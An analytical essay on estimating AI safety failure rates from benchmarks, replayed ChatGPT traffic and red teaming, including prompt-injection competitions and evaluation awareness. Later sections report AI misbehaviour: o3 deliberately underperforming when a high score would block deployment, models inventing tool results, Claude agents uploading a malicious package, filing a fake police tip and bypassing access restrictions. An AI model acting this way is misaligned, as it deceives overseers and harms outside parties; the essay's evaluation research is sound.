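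1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average cluster size and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. Kaur's example has clusters of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. If AdvBench were like this, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound from a clean result would rise from 0.57 to about 2 percent. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

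Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clusters made the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, about three times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Safety benchmarks can have the same structure by design. *S-Eval* (2024) has 20,000 basic requests and 200,000 attack prompts, made by applying ten jailbreak methods to each request. If all ten versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the 200,000 prompts would be only as informative as 20,000. For a claim about jailbreak methods that nobody has tried yet, the relevant sample size is closer to ten, the number of methods in the benchmark.

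### Two failure rates for Claude 2

A 2023 disclosure shows how easily readers can lose track of what a safety test counts. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), which announced a model the company has since replaced many times, mentions an internal test on "a large representative set of harmful prompts" but does not specify what the set represents. The model's technical report described a test with 328 prompts, some of them common jailbreaks from the internet. Four of the prompts produced a harmful response, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* also reported.

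Four of the 328 prompts is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and that the four are prompts with at least one harmful reply. A user's risk per reply depends on the average of q(x), the probability of a harmful reply to prompt x. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply in five estimates the average of 1 − (1 − q(x))^5, which is higher.

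The report did not give the number of harmful replies. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the 1,640 replies. That is the right kind of rate, but treating the replies as 1,640 independent tests would exaggerate its precision, because harmful replies can cluster on the same prompt. On one of the flagged prompts, about half the sampled replies were harmful.

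Some of Anthropic's newer tests use longer interactions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A failure rate per session would differ from both a rate per prompt and a rate per reply.

### How far benchmarks are from real traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. One method compared the prompts' distinctive words, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. By both methods, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real messages (0.057 and 0.055). The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages, so combining them would not produce a test set much closer to a deployment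 distribution.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a list of only harmful requests will differ from traffic that is mostly harmless. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and Kaur states that it does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. The benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary use but still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The similarity scores also do not provide the maximum ratio M or the total variation distance that the transfer bounds require.

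Indirect evidence suggests that benchmarks miss part of the attack traffic as well. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe the usual prompts as short, repetitive, single messages in English. They think this narrowness helps explain why simple tricks work, such as translating a request into another language or putting it in the past tense.

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the 445 benchmarks they examined came with any argument or evidence for their construct validity. As an example of a hidden bias, they describe a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model's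 responses to blunt, obviously criminal requests could fail to predict how it responds to requests with a plausible cover story.

### What fixed sets do well

A fixed set allows different teams to run the same test. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. They found that the length of the replies alone could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30 percent. They then ran 18 attack methods on 33 models under one procedure, and showed that no attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack.

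Testing models on the same prompts also makes comparisons more precise. Kaur calculates that about 3,679 prompts per model give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, assuming the two models' results are independent samples. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts the other model also fails on, the variance of the difference falls by two thirds, so roughly a third as many prompts would be enough.

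Comparisons between models on a fixed set of prompts are less reliable in practice than they seem. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable implementations and got success rates from 71 to 85 percent. They also found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts from a larger set, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of 26 small models with 715,312 evaluations, found that safety rankings shifted substantially depending on how the evaluators handled ambiguous results. Error bars would at least show which comparisons are weakest, but most published scores still lack them, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for calculating them. Even a precise ranking depends on the mix of prompts. If one model is better at refusing copyright requests and another at refusing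 weapons requests, the proportion of each type in the set can decide which model ranks first.

A fixed set of test prompts can detect common failures, which supports Kaur's view that it is an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks close to worthless. If an update made a model fail on 1 percent of requests like those in the set, 520 independent prompts would reveal at least one failure 99.5 percent of the time. A developer can easily repeat that check after every update, as long as nobody has trained the model on the prompts.

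## Replaying real conversations before release

A company with a model already in service can use its own records to weight test prompts by how often they occur in use, which a fixed set of prompts does not do. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now gives it recent conversations that people had with an older model and counts how often the new replies go wrong, a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*. Because the test uses a sample of recent traffic, its forecast of how often replies will go wrong after release is accurate to the extent that future traffic resembles that sample.

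### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the model in use Y and its planned successor X. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, go through five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live product as they can make it.
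3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for X.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so someone who sends a hundred messages a day has a hundred times the weight of someone who sends one. This weighting suits estimating the failure rate per message, but not the share of users who ever encounter a failure.

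X writes only the last reply in a replayed conversation, and Y wrote the earlier ones. If X would have asked a question where Y made a guess, the replay cannot show how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

The last step lets the team check its forecast, such as 16 failures per 100,000 replies, against real traffic. A benchmark score can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict a specific rate. But the same grader, a GPT-5 model with a fixed prompt, labels both the simulated and the real replies, so the check can't detect errors the grader makes on both. If it misses half of all harassment in each set, the predicted and measured rates can match while both are half the true rate. Some of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning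 it writes before answering, and the team warns that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

### How good the forecasts were

The study draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes about or encourages, such as hate, sexual content or unhealthy emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

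For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its work on 6 March 2026, before the release, by publicly recording its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the model was public but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

The simulation was compared with two other ways of predicting how often the new model would fail. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, a selection of real user prompts that had provoked failures before. The other was to assume that the new model would fail as often as the last one.

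The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The two methods can be compared in 27 cases, covering nine categories of forbidden content for each of three changes of model. In 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for the challenging prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

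Part of the gap of 92 to 54 also comes from a single category, extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts in that category, so they always predicted a tie, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the score for large changes is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The team's scoring is fair, because a test on which every model gets full marks is a poor predictor, but the lead in the other categories is modest.

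Half of the forecasts of exact rates fell within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome, according to OpenAI. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for common and rare failures. But some failures are always far more common than others, so any forecast that reflects which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the rates ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates of GPT-5.2.

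The preregistered test results are consistent with this calculation. The simulation was closer than the "nothing changes" assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence). Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation added some bias. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably cares most about the large changes, but those categories can only be identified from the outcome, so a developer reading the forecasts before release cannot know which ones to trust.

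The result of the comparison with the challenging prompts is only slightly firmer. The simulation estimated rates better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in its calculation for the challenging prompts, and correcting it made them a stronger baseline. The team therefore says this result should not count as confirmation.

A few categories show how widely the quality of the forecasts varied. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

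| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

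The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results almost exactly, while a developer who assumed no change would have missed it. The simulation also predicted that the rate of false statements of fact would fall by half, but the rate rose. These two categories nearly cancel out in the team's overall score.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000, a gap too large for chance to explain. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 available GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast rests on about three cases, which puts the 95 percent upper limit at only about 4.4 per 100,000.

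Calculator hacking is also the method's best result in finding new kinds of misalignment. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later run of the automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment showed that the audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

### Changed prefixes and an unfaithful replay

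A forecast can fail because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the live product. Once the new model is in use, the team can separate these errors by replaying the new model's own conversations. Write r(X→Y) for the failure rate when X continues conversations from Y, and r(X) for its failure rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

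In the first ratio on the right, only the source of the prefixes differs. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the replay with GPT-5.4 in the live product, on the same kind of traffic. If the replay were perfect, the second ratio would be 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay accounts for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay used a different sampling system from the one that served real users, and has since fixed this. Errors from the replay and from old prefixes can also offset each other. If old prefixes halve the measured rate and the replay doubles it, the forecast will be correct, but fixing only the replay will make it too low.

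The 2.5-fold figure is useful because it measures how much the change of traffic mattered, where the transfer bounds relied on an assumption. The ratio bound depended on the maximum ratio M, which nobody can measure for real conversations. For the 20 failure sets the team studied, the change mattered little. But the measurement covers one step between similar chat models, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that it does not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools that attracts new uses.

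For the typical category, rates also varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during that time. The team had drawn prefixes from a long period and now thinks the most recent traffic might have worked better.

### Whose conversations are missing

The sample is uniform over eligible messages, and the rules of eligibility exclude a great deal. The team left out

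- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT setting
- ChatGPT Enterprise customers
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- every conversation with an attached file.

Some of these choices were made for privacy and others, such as leaving out files, because of technical limits. Together they exclude a large part of the deployment distribution from the test. Suppose 30 percent of all messages are missing and the simulation correctly forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 for the rest. The overall rate could then be anything from 7 per 100,000 to just above 30 percent. Nobody expects the upper end, but ruling it out takes evidence about the users whose messages are missing, which the replayed conversations don't provide.

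There are reasons to expect the excluded conversations to differ from the sampled ones. Companies that use the API often write their own standing instructions for the model. An attached document can contain text that the model mistakes for a command. People may also choose a Temporary Chat because they want to ask something more sensitive. The prefixes that Williams and colleagues call "representative" therefore represent only file-free ChatGPT conversations by people who share their data. The researchers acknowledge this limit, saying that their estimates best represent the filtered slice of traffic. A summary that omits this qualification extends a well-supported claim about one group to all users without evidence.

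For Codex, the team ran a separate study on employees' use.

### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in a run of 200,000 messages, and 37 percent of such runs would not contain it. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would produce 12,500 failures a day.

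A simulation of one million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million, and a grader or an audit still has to notice it. The need to notice failures raises the lowest rate that a test can rule out, as the team's analysis of new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic shows. The team assumed that its audit would certainly spot any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. For at least ten appearances to be nearly certain, the expected number has to be about 20, which is a rate of one in 35,000 across 700,000 conversations. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the team concluded that none occurred more often than that.

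Much here depends on the assumption that the audit is perfect. The main evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, which is one of several ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. Such corrections don't help with failures that old prefixes never trigger.

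### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could take their place. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

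Forecasts from the old public data were more accurate than one might expect. They were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11. If the estimate from WildChat is 20 failures per 100,000, the true rate is probably between about 2 and 220. That range is narrow enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too wide to show that a small update made a model safer. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

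WildChat can bring out faults that did not exist when people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to its rate in real use. Evidently, a failure that comes mainly from the model can appear on old inputs if they include enough occasions for it. Sheahan and Carroll also hid the chain of thought from the judge, since outsiders rarely see it. The average error for dishonesty and similar misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

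The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. These include false claims of finished work and invented tool results. The reported errors are about 37 times as large as in the other categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average for all eight misalignment categories, since these six make up most of them. The larger figure may come from a different way of averaging, in which a few extreme misses dominate. It still makes sense that the forecasts were worse for these categories, because the WildChat conversations in the study give a model little chance to lie about long tasks. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist only of a greeting.

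### Why ordinary chats rank models like staged crises

A ranking of models based on WildChat prompts was surprisingly close to one based on very different inputs. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses AI to generate long, artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

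Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Everyday conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, easily run tests on ordinary traffic would give some evidence about how a model handles inputs that such traffic almost never contains. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, largely determine Petri's overall scores too. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

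The cautious explanation seems the better one for now. Scores on both tests followed a similar trend over time, and two measures that each improve with newer models will rank a mix of old and new models similarly, even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing models released in the same month, or scoring only Petri's gravest categories, would be a harder test. The data also has weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the model names in the Petri chart from release dates, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing that judge with OpenAI's o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 could have the same bias.

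### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over written test prompts is that models are much worse at telling them from real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and more broadly for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

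| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming in the model's reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming tests check whether a model deceives people or secretly works against them, and reward-hacking tests check whether it games a score instead of doing the task. Most tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The 5 percent of real traffic that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests seemed to be mostly school assignments and people trying out the model's abilities.

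At these rates, a model that behaved well only when it would label its input a test could pass practically every traditional evaluation and misbehave on about 95 percent of real messages. Replayed traffic would reveal the misbehavior, because the model would label only about 5 percent of the replayed conversations as tests.

No one has found a released model that behaves like this, and the table suggests that being able to recognise a test is different from using that information. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 identified every record as a test when asked, but its reasoning during the tasks never mentioned an alignment test. A model can detect something without writing it down, so the low figures in the second and third rows are minimums.

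Direct evidence shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and these remarks causally affected how often it misbehaved. The share of alignment-test samples containing such remarks had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during training aimed purely at capabilities, which included no alignment tasks.

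Recognizing a test does not reliably make a model behave better, because the model may guess wrongly what the test rewards. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment. Between the end of its capability training and its release, the share of samples with metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and the share with misbehavior, such as deliberately answering badly, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In another scenario, where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent over the same period, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better motives in the second scenario or only stopped writing down its suspicions.

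Models can also make the opposite mistake of treating the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

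Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings as fake in some way. An unrealistic test overstates the harm models would do in real use if they are more reckless when they think nothing is at stake, but understates it if they are more careful when they think someone is watching. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore doesn't know which way to correct the result.

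A model's statement that it is in a simulation may also be an excuse. When Anthropic edited the record of the original incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence became unambiguous.

### When the test itself can do harm

Replaying a chat is harmless because no one receives the new reply. But an agent's replies include actions, such as submitting a form or deleting a file, and the most realistic way to test those actions is to carry them out. An unreleased model could then do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

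Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the form was a police department's tip form, which Claude filled with invented information. The disclosure shows that these failures happen but not how often, because Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts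 it reviewed.

Anthropic had deliberately left some of the affected tests online to grade Claude on real-world tasks. While access is off, those tests cannot include live websites, which released agents use every day. The monitoring that would allow access again also changes what evaluators can observe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators therefore learn that the model tried, but not how far it would have gone or whether it would have stopped on its own.

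OpenAI's alternative is to simulate the tools' responses. In the separate Codex study, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.5 continue them before its release. Another model, GPT-5.4, made up what each tool would have returned. To make the results plausible, it could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. The team then asked a judge to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when GPT-5.4 had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

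The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so it may have missed flaws that another model would catch. A second check did not depend on the judge: when GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at close to the rates in real internal use. With simulated tools, a false police tip would count as a failure without reaching the police. This approach worked on sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Evaluators have no such copy of other people's websites, so the simulator would have to invent far more of what the model sees.

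## Red teaming and the inputs an attacker chooses

Replayed conversations come mostly from people who want the model to work, so they can miss inputs that only someone trying to make it fail would send. Red teaming tries to find those inputs before release. Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or goals on which the attackers succeeded. Researchers use the word "adversarial" for three different sets of inputs, and a low attack success rate means something different for each.

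### Attack traffic, red-team findings and the best possible attack

*Attack traffic* consists of the prompts that real attackers send to a released model. These prompts are part of the deployment distribution and occur with real frequencies, so a developer with good records could estimate a failure rate on them. Outside researchers lack the public data needed to make this estimate.

*Red-team findings* are the prompts that a particular team or program comes up with in the time it has. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents through *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a document. Of their 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. All 13 models failed at least once,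 and attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates apply to the attacks the participants thought to try.

*The best possible attack* is the input most likely to make the model fail, among all inputs within stated limits. Its success probability is the maximum of q(x) over S, where S is the set of allowed inputs and q(x) is the probability of a harmful reply to x. Any input a red team finds is also in S, so its success probability can't exceed this maximum. Red teaming can therefore show that the worst case is at least as bad as the failures it finds, but it can't rule out a worse one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a stronger attack lowers the upper bound on a model's worst-case robustness, while a guarantee requires a mathematical certificate.

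In the ten-letter model, a team that tries 10,000 strings will almost certainly find nothing, even though the best possible attack always works. A worst-case claim is about the best possible attack, and red-team findings can refute it but not establish it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against real adversaries and measurement of worst-case robustness as separate reasons for testing. A single input that makes a model fail is enough to show that the model is not robust in the worst case, but if no attacker is likely to find that input, it adds almost nothing to the failure rate on attack traffic.

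### The rules of the game

An evaluator can write down a deployment distribution without looking at the model, but an attacker chooses each new input based on how the model responded to earlier ones. Two models attacked by the same person therefore receive different inputs. Before testing, the evaluator can instead fix a *threat model*, which specifies who attacks, what they know, what they may change and how often they may try.

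Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument about image classifiers, programs that label pictures, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They point out that any attack procedure ignoring the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution.

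Gilmer and colleagues criticised a set of rules that well over fifty papers on defences had adopted. Under these rules, the attacker received a random image and could change its pixels only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer can write any email that still carries the advertisement.

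The usual score under these rules was the share of test images for which a search found a change that fooled the classifier. This score is an average over the data distribution, not a worst-case guarantee, and a weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Later researchers showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported.

A defence that works under one set of rules for the attacker can also fail under another. The best defence then known for images of handwritten digits had survived many attacks that made small changes to the images. Gilmer and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the changes and required only that a person could still read the digit. One of their attacks then succeeded every time, and another, which used no knowledge of the model's internals, needed a median of six tries.

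Some attackers need no skill, because anyone who submits enough ordinary inputs will find one the model gets wrong. Many of the defences help these attackers by raising the error rate on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, takes a different view in a separate passage and asks how often attackers are present. In an example he cites, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers who followed the stated rules were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. This approach treats attack traffic as part of the deployment distribution.

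### What has changed since 2018

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and measure. The limit on pixel changes was artificial, but it gave every research team the same problem. Text has no agreed equivalent. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it, so researchers almost always let the attacker send anything. Deciding whether an attack succeeded also takes more judgement than checking an image label did, and companies update their models without notice, so other teams cannot repeat a test. They consider the objection that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to the real one, but answer that a field unable to solve its well-defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

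Their claim that the best attacks often come from human experts, and that automated search cannot find them, is out of date for prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Against GPT-5.1, in scenarios from the competition, it succeeded far more often than the human participants had. The researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

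Their threat model answers the questions that Gilmer and colleagues posed.

| Question | Threat model for GPT-Red |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | A set outcome, such as leaking private data or running untrusted code |
| What does the attacker know? | Typically the user's latest message and the original content of the item it will alter, and sometimes the target's full response to earlier tries |
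| What may the attacker change? | One tool response, such as a search result, or a small number of unprotected files |
| How often may the attacker try? | A limited number of queries to the target before the final attack |

Even with the threat model fixed, the result depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition when the team reran them. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. On several sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's failure rate was between 11 and 50 percent.

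In an earlier experiment with a different attacking model, success rose with the number of queries, and an attacker that could learn from each failed try did better than one that made the same number of independent tries. The "below 4 percent" result therefore applies to one attacker with one budget. Real attackers might do worse, because the test left out the additional protections around OpenAI's products, or they might do better if they have more time.

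### One campaign is one trial

When a red team finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply to its prompts, because an expert who chooses each of a hundred prompts in light of the last reply is not making independent draws. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge.

This means many red-teaming exercises have far fewer effective trials than they appear to. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red work through ten data-theft tasks, carrying lessons from one to the next, and ran the exercise three times from scratch. By Kaur's count, those thirty task runs amount to three trials. The competition's effective number of trials is likewise closer to its 464 participants than to their 272,000 attempts.

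Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it breaks a model with acceptable risk. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio has the same form as for a clean benchmark:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds.

Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it doesn't break the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, which is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10 percent. An evaluator using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence, assuming failure rates of one in 1,000 for the riskier model and one in 2,000 for the safer one.

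Now suppose the campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones. It then fails on 10 percent of unsafe models and 15 percent of safe ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Five such campaigns give 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign in the previous example. If the two rates were equal, no number of failed campaigns would give any evidence.

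The value of a campaign therefore depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀, and an attack success rate against unsafe models gives only q₁. The gap matters for successful campaigns too. If a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, a success raises the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6 percent.

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the method, not as estimates for any real procedure. Measuring q₁ requires a *positive control*, a model that evaluators already know can do the harmful thing. Medical laboratories likewise check a virus test on a sample that contains the virus. Without a control, evaluators can't rule out that a red team found nothing because it lacked skill. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red teams get those models to do the harmful thing.

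A few runs on the control are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If nine of ten campaigns break it, the 95 percent confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10 percent, a failed campaign provides about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that evaluators know to be acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious estimate, since it gives a lower limit on the evidence from a failed campaign.

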